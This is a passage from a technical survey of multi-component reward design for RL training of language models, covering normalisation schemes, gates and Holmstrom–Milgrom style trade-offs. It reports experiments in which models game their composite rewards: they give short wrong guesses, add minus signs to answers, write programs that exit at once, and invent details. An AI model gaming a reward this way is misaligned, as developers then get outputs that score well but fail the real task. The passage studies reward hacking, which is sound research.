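A rule can't easily make the order of A and B depend only on their own scores and also keep that order under any rescaling of either component. Rescaling can make A's lead on one component as large or as small as we like compared with B's lead on the other, so such a rule can consider only which response is ahead on each component, not by how much. Arrow's theorem then applies, so a rule that meets the theorem's other conditions must let one component decide the order whenever the responses differ on it. The economist Amartya Sen proved a version of this result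 in 1970. MO-GRPO and GDPO avoid giving one component this control by letting the rest of the group affect the order.

In groups of two, the formulas reduce to a majority vote. Standardising two different scores always gives −1 and 1, however close they were, so each response receives the weight of every component on which it scores higher. A lead of 0.01 on brevity then cancels a lead of 0.9 on correctness.

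### What separate normalisation repairs

The argument for GDPO is that summing the rewards before normalising them discards information, since a correct but badly formatted answer can tie with a well-formatted wrong one. *BalCapRL* (2026), a paper on training models to caption images, proves that summing first gives many different reward profiles the same advantage, while normalising each component separately generally does not.

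In a group of four responses scoring (1, 0), (0, 1), (0, 1) and (1, 1), a summed reward gives the first three the same advantage of −0.58. Before its final rescaling, GDPO gives −0.73 to the first and −0.42 to the next two. It separates them only because the components have different spreads. Three of the four responses succeed on component 2 and only two succeed on component 1, so failing on component 2 is rarer and lowers the advantage more. GDPO would prefer (1, 0) if the success rates were reversed, and the tie would remain if the spreads were equal.

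In one of Liu and colleagues' examples, three responses score 1, 1 and 0 on one component and 0, 0 and 1 on another. Liu and colleagues say GDPO gives these responses non-zero advantages. The standardised scores on each component are non-zero, but with equal weights, each response's two standardised scores cancel exactly when added.

The extra information can also favour the wrong response. *Learn What's Left, Not What's Mastered* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which two responses tie under a summed reward, but GDPO ranks the less correct one higher because nearly all the responses already have good format. The effect can be large. Suppose that in a group of 16, half the responses are correct and all but one have the right format. If the badly formatted response is correct, its advantage is 1 − 3.87 = −2.87, while a wrong answer in the right format gets −1 + 0.26 =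 −0.74. The wrong answer still ranks higher even if correctness has twice the weight of format.

Dividing by a small spread also magnifies noise. *RAGEN-2* (2026), a study of agent training, proves this for ordinary GRPO. For a given level of noise, the lowest possible error in the estimated update is inversely proportional to the variance of the reward, so halving the standard deviation quadruples that minimum error. GDPO does the same division for each component, so when responses score nearly the same on a component, small random differences between them probably have a similar effect.

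Two of GDPO's benefits do not depend on breaking ties. It reinforces a win on two components more strongly than a win on one, and it stops a component from dominating just because its scores are on a larger scale.

A developer can get part of this benefit without making the order of responses depend on the group. Hu, Jing and colleagues (2026), in *CorrGRPO*, keep the summed reward in the numerator and change only the divisor. The variance of a sum includes every component's variance and covariances, and in their example one large-scale component supplies 91% of it. They replace the covariances with correlations, which have no scale. All responses in a group still share one divisor, so they rank by their total rewards. However, responses with equal totals still tie, and a large-scale component still dominates the numerator.

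Another option is to measure each component's standard deviation once, on a fixed set of responses, and use it throughout training. This puts the components on a comparable scale, and the order of two responses no longer depends on the rest of the group. Slightly unequal fixed weights would then break the ties in the same direction every time. However, the measured standard deviations become outdated as the model changes.

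### Who could exploit the dependence

In ordinary decisions, whoever proposes the options can exploit rank reversal. Saaty describes shops that make a $300 product look like good value by placing a similar one at $1,000 beside it. In training, the policy generates all the responses in a group independently, so no single response can affect which others it is compared with.

A response cannot raise its own advantage under MO-GRPO by getting worse on a component while the others in the group stay the same. If its standardised score on the component is z and there are n responses, raising the raw score changes the standardised one at a rate of

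(1/std) × [1 − (1 + z²)/n]

This is never negative, because z² cannot exceed n − 1. But a response can still fall in the ranking when it improves. In the next example, E's correctness rises from 0.5 to 1.0 and nothing else changes.

| Response | Correctness | Brevity | Advantage before | Advantage after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| E | 0.5, then 1.0 | 0.0 | 0.19 | 0.34 |
| F | 0.0 | 1.0 | 0.13 | 0.37 |
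| G | 0.25 | 0.3 | −0.32 | −0.71 |

E's advantage goes up, but F's goes up by more, so F now ranks first. E's improvement more than doubles the spread of correctness, so each point of correctness counts for less than half as much as before. E's raw lead over F on correctness doubles, but its standardised lead falls slightly, from 2.45 to 2.35.

Min-max rescaling within a group lets a response gain more directly at the others' expense. Suppose a reward function rescales brevity this way and three responses have 200, 400 and 600 tokens. They score 1, 0.5 and 0, so the shortest is 0.5 above the group mean. If the shortest shrinks to 100 tokens, its score stays at 1 but the middle response's falls to 0.4, which puts the shortest 0.53 above the mean.

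Gao, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament*, prove that this is a general feature of GRPO without division by the standard deviation. When each response's reward depends symmetrically on the rest of its group, the expected update follows the gradient of

own reward + α × (effect on the other responses' rewards), with α = −1/(n − 1)

An update that maximised the group's average reward would have α = 1. GRPO's α is negative, so it credits a response for lowering the rewards of the others. The effect weakens in larger groups but never changes sign. Training runs on a nine-billion-parameter model ended close to where the theory predicted.

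Gao and colleagues' identity can be applied to component-wise standardisation, which they do not analyse, if we ignore GDPO's final rescaling. The standardised scores in a group always add up to zero, so any gain for one response is offset by losses among the others, and no policy can raise the total by manipulating the spreads. The update favours responses that do well compared with the current policy's other responses.

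The policy still determines the standard deviations, and therefore how much each component counts relative to the others. If a share p of responses succeed on a yes-or-no component, its standard deviation in a large group is the square root of p(1 − p). Divided by this standard deviation, the gap between success and failure is 2 at 50% success and 3.33 at 90%. Above 50%, a component therefore counts for more as the policy gets better at it. If correctness and brevity both start at 50%, giving up one for the other has no effect on the advantage. If brevity then rises to 90% while correctness stays at 50%, giving up correctness for brevity raises the advantage by 1.33.

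If correctness falls to 10%, its gap is also worth 3.33, and the trade is neutral again. But this offset occurs only in groups with at least one correct response. With eight responses per prompt and a 10% success rate, 43% of groups have none, so correctness has no influence in them.

All of this follows from the formulas, but it is conjecture whether real training drifts far enough for it to matter, or whether a policy could learn to steer the spreads over many updates. Umer and colleagues treat such drift as a warning sign. Their method also standardises each dimension of quality separately, and it tracks each dimension's share of the total variance, on the theory that a policy exploiting one dimension will concentrate the variance there. When the shares move too far from their starting values, the method lowers the weight of dimensions whose share has grown and raises the weight of the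 others.

A share can also shrink because the policy has mastered a dimension, and then this correction would give more weight to a dimension that needs no further work. Wang and colleagues' remedy instead lowers a component's weight as its average score approaches the maximum. The spread alone is not enough to choose between the two corrections, because it is small both when nearly every response succeeds and when nearly every response fails.

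## Why a monotone rule can still sacrifice a component

When a rule is monotone and its weights are fixed, making one component worse never raises the composite by itself. But it can free effort to improve another component, and that improvement may raise the composite by more than the first change lowered it.

### Twelve units of effort

Suppose a policy has 12 units of effort to divide between two components. Effort stands for anything the model has in limited supply, such as the tokens in a response. A point of component 1 costs 1 unit and a point of component 2 costs 4, so the policy can reach any scores x₁ and x₂ that satisfy

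x₁ + 4x₂ = 12

The table gives the scores that maximise three monotone rules, first without a limit on component 1 and then with its score capped at 5.

| Rule | Best scores | Best scores with component 1 capped at 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Sum | (12, 0) | (5, 1.75) |
| Product | (6, 1.5) | (5, 1.75) |
| Minimum | (2.4, 2.4) | (2.4, 2.4) |

The exchange rate of a rule is the number of points of component 1 that make up for losing one point of component 2. In this example, giving up one point of component 2 saves the policy enough effort to gain 4 points of component 1. The trade raises the composite whenever this gain is larger than the exchange rate.

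With the plain sum, the exchange rate is 1 everywhere, so the trade keeps raising the total until component 2 reaches zero. With the product, the rate is x₁/x₂, which rises as component 2 falls and reaches 4 at (6, 1.5). With the minimum, no amount of component 1 makes up for a loss on component 2 once component 2 is the lower score.

For a weighted sum, the exchange rate is w₂/w₁. At a rate of 3.9, the best scores are (12, 0), and at 4.1 they are (0, 3). At exactly 4, every division of effort ties, so no choice of weights makes a mixture strictly best. This is partly because each additional point on a component takes a fixed amount of effort in this example. Suppose instead that the score on component 1 is the square root of the effort spent on it, and the score on component 2 is half the square root of the effort spent on it. The unweighted sum is then highest with 9.6 units of effort on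 component 1 and 2.4 on component 2.

A cap on component 1 also protects component 2, because effort spent on component 1 beyond the cap adds nothing to the reward. The first 5 units of effort bring component 1 to its cap, and the other 7 add 1.75 points to component 2. But the cap helps only if some effort is left over after reaching it. With 4 units in total, maximizing the sum still gives (4, 0).

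### The multitask model

*Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) studies the same choice for employees. A worker divides effort among several tasks, and the employer pays a fixed wage plus a rate for each measured result. The worker puts more hours into a task until the pay for another hour only just makes up for the burden of working it. If that burden depends only on total hours, it is the same whichever task the hour goes to, so the worker will divide time between two tasks only if both pay the same per hour.

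Their main concern is a task that the employer can't measure and therefore can't pay for. For example, teachers whose pay depends on test scores may neglect curiosity and creative thinking. If the tests measure basic skills without error, the best rate of pay for an hour spent on them is

value of the hour − value of an hour of the unmeasured task × hours of it displaced

Suppose an hour of basic skills is worth 3, an hour of creative thinking is worth 4, and each extra hour of basic skills displaces half an hour of creative thinking. The best rate is 3 − 4 × 0.5 = 1. If creative thinking is worth 8 instead, the best rate is −1, even though basic skills are valuable and the tests are accurate. Holmstrom and Milgrom also prove that a fixed wage can be best when the unmeasured task is essential and the worker is willing to do some work without extra pay.

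Training has no exact counterpart to a fixed wage, because a model learns nothing from a constant reward. The nearest equivalent is a penalty for moving away from the starting policy, which preserves some of the qualities the reward leaves out. Holmstrom and Milgrom's other remedy, in which an employer restricts a competing activity instead of paying more for the neglected one, is easier to apply to training. For example, a developer can set a hard length limit instead of rewarding brevity.

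Wang and Huang (2026), in *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*, apply the model to AI training. They suppose that the reward drives a share s of the model's behaviour and the developer's real aims drive the rest. Each quality then has an effective weight:

s × (its weight in the reward) + (1 − s) × (its true weight)

Suppose two qualities each have a true weight of 1, but only one is in the reward, with a weight of 2. If s is 0.5, their effective weights are 1.5 and 0.5. If each quality is the square root of the effort spent on it, the unrewarded one gets 10% of the effort instead of half. A rewarded quality doesn't always get too much effort when its reward weight exceeds its true weight, contrary to what Wang and Huang say, because a third quality may be overweighted by even more and draw effort away from the other two.

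A learned reward model also has exchange rates between components, although nobody chose them. In *Rent-Seeking Language Models*, Wang, Du and colleagues (2026) trained small models against two reward models that did not check facts. One gave higher scores for confident specifics, and the policies trained on it invented details about non-existent studies, laws and towns in 97% to 100% of probes. The other gave higher scores for appearing diligent, and its policies left 67% or 98% of factual questions unanswered, typically explaining how to look the answer up. Both reward models scored agreeing with a user's wrong suggestion about the same as disagreeing, and the policies did not come to agree more often.

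### Qualities the reward leaves out

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) studies a reward that covers only some of the attributes people care about. It proves that if optimisation converges, every omitted attribute ends at its lowest possible value. If an omitted attribute were any higher, lowering it would free resources to raise a rewarded one.

This need not be a disaster, since the lowest value may be tolerable. But Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell give a condition under which the loss has no limit. Loosely, the condition is that any change to the world, taken far enough, leads to a state that is either impossible or undesirable. If that holds and at least one omitted attribute can fall far enough, optimising the incomplete reward eventually pushes people's utility below any given level.

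"Consequences of Misaligned AI" gives the example of a recommendation system with four attributes: advertising revenue, engagement quality, diversity of content and community well-being. People's utility is the sum of the four, and the sum of their squares cannot exceed 100. Suppose the attributes start at 1, 1, 7 and 7, none can go below zero, and the system is rewarded only for revenue and engagement. If it shifts resources from the last two attributes to the first two, keeping each pair equal, utility rises from 16 to 20 when all four attributes are at 5. It then falls to 14.1, with the rewarded attributes at 7.07 and the others at zero.

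Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell define an attribute's sensitivity as the extra utility from raising it, divided by how much of the shared constraint the increase uses up. Rewarding revenue and engagement is right at the start, because their sensitivities are seven times those of the other two attributes. When all four attributes reach 5, their sensitivities are equal, and any further trade between them lowers utility. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that a reward covering the most sensitive attributes is safe for small steps, provided the system wastes no resources and someone keeps updating which attributes the reward covers.

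Leaving a component out of the reward is the same as giving it a weight of zero. In the effort example, maximizing the sum leads to (12, 0) whether component 2 has a weight of 0 or 3.9. Including a component therefore doesn't protect it until its weight passes the break-even point.

### Why the easier component wins from any start

In the effort example, the policy reaches the best available scores immediately, but GRPO learns from sampled responses and might settle on different ones. Li and colleagues prove where an idealised version of GRPO ends up. Their model has one prompt and two yes-or-no components, a primary one such as correctness and an auxiliary one such as brevity. The policy chooses among three behaviours, here called guessing, working and doing nothing useful.

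| Behaviour | Earns both | Brevity only | Correctness only | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guessing | η | 1 − η | 0 | 0 |
| Working | η | 0 | (1 − η)ρ | (1 − η)(1 − ρ) |
| Nothing useful | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The parameter η is the chance that one response earns both components, so it measures how compatible they are. ρ is the chance that working earns correctness when it does not earn both. With η = 0.1 and ρ = 0.9, guessing always earns brevity and earns correctness 10% of the time. Working earns correctness 91% of the time and brevity 10% of the time.

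The theorem covers any rule f that treats the components alike, never falls when one improves, and pays more for one success than for none. These conditions make the expected reward for guessing higher than the expected reward for working by

(1 − η)(1 − ρ) × (f(1, 0) − f(0, 0))

For the plain sum, the gap is 0.9 × 0.1 × 1 = 0.09. It is positive whenever η and ρ are both below 1, because guessing always earns at least one component and working sometimes earns none. Li and colleagues prove that the probability of guessing then tends to 1 from any starting policy.

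The proof compares a guess with a piece of work, matched so that one earns both components exactly when the other does. The guess never scores lower, and it scores higher whenever the work fails. In GRPO, raising a response's reward never lowers its advantage, so guessing has a higher expected advantage than working, and both have a higher one than doing nothing useful. But GRPO also updates common behaviours more strongly than rare ones, so working can gain on guessing at first if it starts out more common. As the useless behaviour dies out, only guessing and working remain. Advantages average zero over the policy, so guessing must then have a positive advantage and working a negative one, and the policy moves towards guessing from then on.

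The idealised algorithm can take a very long time to reach 99% guessing. It takes 10,235 updates with η = 0.1 and ρ = 0.9 if the initial policy guesses 5% of the time and works 45% of the time. It takes about a million with η = 0.8 and ρ = 0.5 if the initial policy guesses 1% of the time and works 19% of the time.

The theorem covers the soft minimum, because it gives some reward when only one component succeeds. It does not cover the minimum and the product, which give a reward only when both succeed. Under those two rules, guessing and working earn the same reward equally often, so the policy ends up with whichever is more common at the start. If η is zero, neither earns any reward and the policy doesn't change. The proof also does not cover MO-GRPO, which standardises each component separately. In Li and colleagues' calculations for groups of eight and ρ = 0.9, MO-GRPO also ends in guessing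 when η is below about 0.18, and above that the outcome depends on the initial policy.

The proof uses the average update instead of random samples and omits any penalty for moving away from the starting policy. It also fixes η and ρ, although a real model may get better at working as it trains. The most important restriction is that no behaviour reliably earns both components. If the model could always give short correct answers, they would earn a higher total reward than guessing.

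### When the outcome counts as hacking

A collapse into guessing counts as multi-reward hacking only if some policy with a lower composite earns more true reward, which depends on what the developer wants. If only correctness matters, it is hacking whenever ρ is above zero. If the true reward is a weighted sum with a weight of v₁ on correctness and a smaller weight of v₂ on brevity, working is better than guessing by

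(1 − η)(ρv₁ − v₂)

so the collapse is hacking only when ρv₁ exceeds v₂. With true weights of 0.9 and 0.1, η = 0.1 and ρ = 0.9, working is worth 0.83 and guessing 0.19. If the problem is so hard that ρ is 0.1, guessing is slightly better, because the model gives up a certain gain in brevity for a small chance of being correct.

Putting the true weights into the composite works in this model if training follows the exact gradient of the expected composite, but GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. Suppose that one of eight responses earns only brevity and the rest earn nothing. The brief response has an advantage of 2.65 whether brevity has a weight of 0.5 or 0.001, because the division cancels the weight. Most groups look like this on hard prompts.

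Li and colleagues calculated that with η = 0 and ρ at 0.2 or below, GRPO ended in guessing at every weight ratio they tried, down to 0.001, even when 85% of the starting policy's responses were attempts to work. Removing the division restores the correct threshold. Without that change, no single weight is safe for a set of prompts that includes very hard ones.

### The matching result for a gate

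Li and colleagues' gated rule pays for brevity only when the answer is correct:

R = correctness × (1 + g × brevity) / (1 + g)

With g = 1, a short correct answer earns 1, a long correct one earns 0.5 and a wrong one earns 0. Working now has a higher expected reward than guessing, by (1 − η)ρ/(1 + g), which is 0.405 when η = 0.1 and ρ = 0.9. A wrong answer always gets the lowest possible reward, so its advantage is never positive. Li and colleagues prove that the probability of working tends to 1 from any starting point for any positive g, provided ρ > 0 and η < 1. Training with the gated reward takes 395 updates to reach working from the starting point where training with the summed reward took 10,235 to reach guessing.

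The result holds only if the developer gates on the right component. If brevity were the gate and correctness the bonus, the same argument would favour guessing. A correctness gate also selects working when guessing would earn more true reward. With true weights of 0.9 and 0.1, η = 0.1 and ρ = 0.05, this choice lowers true reward by about 0.05. That is small next to the 0.64 that the sum loses when ρ is 0.9, but it shows that a gate also embodies a judgement about how to trade one component against another.

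### Components that overlap

Duplicating a component changes the exchange rate even if no one changes the weights. If a reward includes brevity in words and brevity in tokens, each with a weight of 1, brevity has a total weight of 2. In the effort example, five copies of component 2 would move the sum's answer from (12, 0) to (0, 3). Two copies would move the product's answer from (6, 1.5) to (4, 2), while the minimum would stay at (2.4, 2.4).

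Partial overlap has a weaker version of this effect. Olaleye, Moribo and colleagues (2026), in *Whitened Advantage Summation Policy Optimization*, analyse sums of standardised components. The covariance between component k and the total is

wₖ + Σⱼ wⱼ × (correlation between j and k)

where j runs over the other components. Suppose accuracy has a weight of 1, format has a weight of 0.5, and their correlation is 0.6. Their covariances with the total are 1.3 and 1.1, so they influence the total almost equally despite the two-to-one weights. Gating increases such overlap, since a gated format reward is zero whenever accuracy fails.

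A composite reward counts the same thing twice when two of its components measure it, but correlation alone does not show that this is happening. Correctness and clarity may rise together because better reasoning improves both, and a developer who values each separately should reward each. Olaleye and colleagues likewise say that correlation needs no correction if the weights apply to the raw rewards.

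Their own remedy, called whitening, transforms the scores so that they are uncorrelated before adding them. With two components, weights a > b > 0 and correlation c, the less important component gets a negative weight whenever

c > 2ab / (a² + b²)

Suppose accuracy has a weight of 1 and format a weight of 0.3. If the correlation between the two rewards is above 0.55, decorrelating them before summing makes the effective weight on format negative. At a correlation of 0.98, the effective weights are 2.94 for accuracy and −2.01 for format, so a sum that was monotone in both rewards now rewards worse format. In a mathematics run with the original weights of 1 and 0.3, the average format reward fell from 0.67 to 0.13 while accuracy kept rising.

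*Intra-Rubric Reward Divergence* (2026) uses a different transformation to add an overall preference score to a rubric. It first removes the part of the score that the rubric already predicts, so that the reward does not count the same qualities twice. In *GEOMA*, Gupta, Srivastava and colleagues combine a transformation that removes correlations with a soft minimum or a product-like rule.

*MatrixReward* (2026) avoids negative weights. It weights each criterion by its spread times the sum of 1 minus its correlation with each of the others, then rescales the weights to add up to 1. If three criteria have equal spreads, two are identical and the third is uncorrelated with them, the weights are 0.25, 0.25 and 0.5, so the two copies together count as much as the third criterion. However, the method computes these weights from the current responses, so replacing one response can change them.

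Merging duplicates before training avoids both problems. It also matters for methods that randomly leave out criteria to make a rubric harder to exploit. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) points out that if three criteria state the same requirement and each has an independent 50% chance of being left out, the requirement disappears only 12.5% of the time. Leaving out all three together restores the intended 50%.

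### The case for and against compensation

If the weights correctly reflect how much of one component is worth giving up for another, the policy is right to give up the component that takes more effort to improve. The table shows what each rule's best scores in the effort example are worth if the developer's real aim is the sum, the product or the minimum.

| Rule used in training | Scores | Worth as a sum | Worth as a product | Worth as a minimum |
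|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sum | (12, 0) | 12 | 0 | 0 |
| Product | (6, 1.5) | 7.5 | 9 | 1.5 |
| Minimum | (2.4, 2.4) | 4.8 | 5.76 | 2.4 |

A developer who wants the sum but trains on the minimum loses 60% of the achievable value, so forbidding compensation sacrifices a lot when the components really are substitutes, such as two minor matters of style. A developer who wants the minimum but trains on the sum loses all of the achievable value. Training on the product retains 62.5% in both cases, which makes it a reasonable choice here for a developer who is unsure whether they want the sum or the minimum.

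The best argument against a weighted sum is that people rarely know how much of one component they would trade for another at the extremes. A developer may be happy to lose 0.1 of correctness for 0.5 of brevity when correctness is 0.9, but might refuse the same trade when correctness is only 0.1. A weighted sum uses the same rate in both cases. Maximisation tends to push the policy to those extremes, where the developer's judgement is least likely to apply.

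Rubrics with many criteria make this worse. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) describes the usual rubric reward as the weighted share of criteria that a response meets, so meeting easy criteria can make up for missing a critical one. Suppose the critical criterion has a weight of 5 and nine easy criteria have a weight of 1 each. A response that meets only the easy criteria scores 9/14, or 0.64, while a response that meets only the critical criterion scores 5/14, or 0.36.

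### What strict rules cost

Gates, products and minimums give the policy little to learn from when success is rare. *When Sparse Reward Meets Dense Distillation* (2026) notes that if all responses in a group get the same reward, every GRPO advantage is zero and the group contributes no reward gradient. With a success rate of 1% and eight responses per prompt, a gate on success leaves 92% of groups with no reward gradient.

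Verma describes an agent that must fill in, review and submit a form. If each step earns a reward, the agent may collect the rewards for the early steps and never submit. Rewarding the steps only after a submission removes that incentive, but a new agent that never submits then learns nothing from filling in fields correctly. Verma therefore recommends such a hard gate only once the agent sometimes succeeds.

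The harm a gate does depends on whether the signal it removes was useful. Early credit for filling in fields helps because it is a step towards submitting the form. Shortening a wrong answer doesn't bring the model closer to a correct one, and without a gate, brevity would be the only thing rewarded in a group with no correct answers. The gate can also make the weights easier to use among correct answers. Liu and colleagues found that models responded more predictably to the weight on length when only correct answers earned credit for length.

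When scores are continuous, the developer must also choose a threshold. *Tackling Length Inflation Without Trade-offs* (2026) shows that multiplying a length reward by the task reward is the same as gating when the task reward is 0 or 1, and acts as a gradual gate otherwise. In its experiments, thresholded gates on continuous rewards performed worse than multiplication and produced overly short responses.

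Strict rules also depend heavily on the least accurately measured component. Suppose all five components of a response deserve 5 out of 10, four graders are exact, and the fifth makes normally distributed random errors with a standard deviation of 1. The mean of the five scores then has a standard deviation of 0.2, while the minimum has a standard deviation of 0.58. The minimum also averages 4.6 instead of 5, because the fifth grader's errors can lower it but not raise it.

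A gate has a similar weakness, but only in the component it depends on. If the correctness grader wrongly rejects a tenth of correct answers, those answers lose their credit for every gated component. If the policy finds a wrong answer that the grader accepts, that answer also receives credit for brevity.

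## Training experiments on tasks with checkable answers

Algebra shows which trade-offs between components raise a composite reward, but not whether a language model learns to make them during training. Mathematics, programming and factual questions are good tasks for testing this, because a program can check each answer and so measure correctness separately from the reward.

### Accuracy can fall while the reward rises

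Yuan and colleagues used GRPO to train Qwen3-4B, a four-billion-parameter model, on 10,000 maths problems. The reward was the sum of three components, each between 0 and 1. Accuracy was 1 for a correct final answer. Format was 1 if the response consisted of a reasoning block followed by an answer block. Length was 1 for responses of up to 2,800 tokens and 0 at 3,000, the longest response allowed.

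Between steps 35 and 40, the average reward rose from 1.445 to 1.973 while accuracy fell from 0.258 to 0.090. The format and length rewards together rose from 1.187 to 1.883, out of a possible 2. Responses became much shorter, and wrong answers in the right format soon dominated.

A 1,000-token solution could earn all 3 points, so the length component did not require short answers. But a response that hits the 3,000-token limit loses its length credit, and also its format credit because its answer block is unfinished. If a long attempt solves the problem in time with probability p and otherwise hits the limit, it earns 3p points on average. A quick wrong answer earns 2, so guessing earns more points when p is below two thirds.

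The table gives each model's scores after training, averaged over three sets of competition-style problems. "Adaptive" is Yuan and colleagues' method, which changes the weights during training.

| Model | Weights | Accuracy | Format | Length | Average of the three |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | Untrained | 55.92 | 25.58 | 56.42 | 45.97 |
| Qwen3-4B | Equal | 37.53 | 94.36 | 94.18 | 75.35 |
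| Qwen3-4B | Adaptive | 60.72 | 70.19 | 69.34 | 66.75 |
| DeepSeek-Math-7B | Untrained | 8.49 | 19.93 | 68.51 | 32.31 |
| DeepSeek-Math-7B | Equal | 15.87 | 97.80 | 97.80 | 70.49 |
| DeepSeek-Math-7B | Adaptive | 18.60 | 97.19 | 97.12 | 70.97 |

The last column is the equal-weight reward divided by three, so it favours the policy that exploited that reward and is a poor guide to which method is better. For Qwen3-4B, equal weights score well above adaptive weights in this column, although their accuracy is 23 points lower.

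DeepSeek-Math-7B's accuracy rose under equal weights, but Yuan and colleagues' comparison has no accuracy-only run, so it is unknown whether the other two components made the gain smaller. Li and colleagues did train on correctness alone. They measured pass@4, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in four attempts. Qwen3-4B scored 0.076 before training, 0.220 after training on the sum of correctness and brevity, and 0.634 after training on correctness alone. The low starting score is probably due in large part to a 512-token limit, since the untrained model's responses averaged 497 tokens.

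Hard problems can also make a collapse difficult to detect from accuracy. When Li and colleagues trained a small Llama model on problems it could rarely solve, its guesses of about eight tokens were right 17.2% of the time, compared with 20.1% for a model trained on correctness alone.

Yuan and colleagues found a similar trade-off in answers that must cite their sources. When correctness and citation quality were weighted equally, Llama-3.1-8B's citation score on one set of questions rose from 38.9 to 71.7, while its correctness fell from 21.7 to 14.8. On another set, both scores rose. In one example, the correct answer was "Rob Davies", and the response cited the document containing his name but described a government department and never named him.

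### A search agent with five components

Verma (2026), in *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, describes training a Qwen3-4B agent to answer questions with a search tool. He began by rewarding correctness alone, but accuracy levelled off below that of a smaller published agent. He then added terms for the agent's behaviour, which made the reward a weighted sum of five components:

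R = F1 + a × grounding − b × cost − c × redundancy − d × malformed calls

F1 measures the overlap between the agent's answer and the reference answer. Grounding measures how much of the answer appears in the retrieved passages. The penalties apply to tool calls, repeated searches and calls that the software can't parse.

Verma writes that reward and accuracy diverged at about step 1302, but in his log they diverged earlier. By step 1000, the training score had risen to about 0.50 and grounding to about 88%, while average exact-match accuracy had fallen to 19.9%, from 26.8% at step 500. At step 1302 the run broke down, with responses growing until they hit the length limit. Verma doubled the limit, but the run broke down again at step 1416, so he concluded that the structure of the reward was the cause.

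The evidence does not fully support that conclusion. Doubling the limit makes truncation an unlikely cause, but an agent trained on F1 alone also collapsed, at around step 600, after it began making needless tool calls. In a later test, an agent trained on an ungated sum did not collapse, though its accuracy declined. The sum may well have caused the decline in accuracy between steps 500 and 1000, but the collapse at step 1302 could have come from a more general instability in training this agent.

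The evaluations were also noisy. Verma at first compared checkpoints on about 36 questions from each dataset. He later evaluated his best agent twice, with 500 questions per dataset each time, and got averages of 30.8% and 23.1%. He has not resolved the difference.

### The same rewards under different rules

Li and colleagues compared many more rules. Each run paired correctness with one other yes-or-no component, which they planted to see whether training would exploit it:

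- Brief: the response has fewer than 200 tokens.
- Negative: the final answer is below zero, as it should be for about 5% of the problems.
- Fast: the program runs in under 60 milliseconds.
- Exit: the program finishes in under 3 milliseconds, which no correct program did.

The table gives pass@4 on held-out problems for Qwen3 models with 1.7 and 4 billion parameters. A dash marks a combination that is not in the comparison.

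| Rule | Brief, 1.7B | Brief, 4B | Negative, 1.7B | Negative, 4B | Fast, 1.7B | Fast, 4B | Exit, 1.7B | Exit, 4B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 0.140 | 0.076 | 0.140 | 0.076 | 0.176 | 0.459 | 0.176 | 0.459 |
| Correctness only | 0.481 | 0.634 | 0.481 | 0.634 | 0.325 | 0.593 | 0.325 | 0.593 |
| Equal-weight sum | 0.138 | 0.220 | 0.026 | 0.041 | 0.096 | 0.350 | 0.000 | 0.108 |
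| Sum weighted 0.9 to 0.1 | 0.202 | 0.213 | 0.040 | 0.616 | – | – | – | – |
| Minimum | 0.142 | 0.219 | 0.387 | 0.051 | – | – | – | – |
| Constraint | 0.140 | 0.222 | 0.035 | 0.040 | – | – | – | – |
| Sum, no division by the spread | 0.174 | 0.212 | 0.036 | 0.039 | 0.132 | 0.391 | 0.008 | 0.075 |
| MO-GRPO | 0.151 | 0.217 | 0.033 | 0.021 | 0.148 | 0.372 | 0.016 | 0.123 |
| Gate on correctness | 0.453 | 0.581 | 0.494 | 0.632 | 0.355 | 0.595 | 0.335 | 0.585 |

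The models trained on composite rewards found simple shortcuts. When asked for the remainder of 46⁹²⁵ divided by 21, a model trained on correctness alone worked through the problem in 205 tokens and correctly answered 4. The model trained on the sum of correctness and brevity wrote only a boxed 1, a wrong answer that took eight tokens. Models trained with the negative-answer component put a minus sign on nearly everything, and those trained with the exit component wrote programs that stopped immediately.

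Lowering the weight on the planted component usually did not prevent collapse. Li and colleagues tried weights from 0.1 to 0.5 on the 1.7B model with a component that rewarded negative answers. Smaller weights delayed the collapse, but every run ended with nearly 100% negative answers and 2–3% accuracy, compared with 31% when the reward was correctness alone. With the 4B model, however, a weight of 0.1 kept pass@4 at 0.616, so a developer who tested that weight only on the larger model would have thought it safe.

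The constraint runs suggest that the damage is hard to undo. In these runs, a rule added a bonus for the planted behaviour until half the responses showed it, then reduced the bonus. The bonus reached zero within about twenty steps of that point, and training continued on correctness alone, but the models trained for brevity still ended up giving nine-token guesses. They probably never recovered because they no longer wrote out their working, which left the algorithm few worked solutions to reinforce.

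A penalty for moving away from the starting policy did not help either. The sum collapsed as before with a coefficient of 0.01, and the models barely improved on their starting accuracy with a coefficient of 1.

Results for other models were mostly similar but less uniform. With the negative-answer component, the sum reduced Llama-3.1-8B's pass@4 to 0.075, compared with 0.926 for correctness alone. Qwen3-30B's accuracy matched the correctness-only run for most of training, then fell to 4.4%, so a shorter experiment would not have shown the problem. With the brevity component, the same model's answers shrank to nine tokens early in training. It then recovered and finished at 57.9% accuracy, compared with 70.8% for correctness alone. Llama-3.1-8B, trained on the sum with a 128-token target, still reasoned within the limit and kept its accuracy between 55% and 62%.

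Some of the collapsed policies look better if the developer wants responses that are both correct and short. Of the responses from the 4B model trained on correctness alone, 11.8% were correct and under 200 tokens. For the guessing policy, the figure was 20.7%, because bare guesses are sometimes right. For the gate, it was 33.2%.

### What a gate still trades away

Li and colleagues' gate counts the second component only when the answer is correct. It prevented the collapse in every setting they tested, including one that combined correctness, brevity and negative answers. In that setting, the 4B model's accuracy was 45.2% with the gate and 1.8% with the summed reward.

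Training with the gate still traded some correctness for brevity. The 4B model's responses were 44% shorter than when it was rewarded for correctness alone, and its accuracy on a single attempt fell from 50.3% to 43.8%. Of the 1.7B model's responses, 55% were under the length target, and about 70% of those were wrong.

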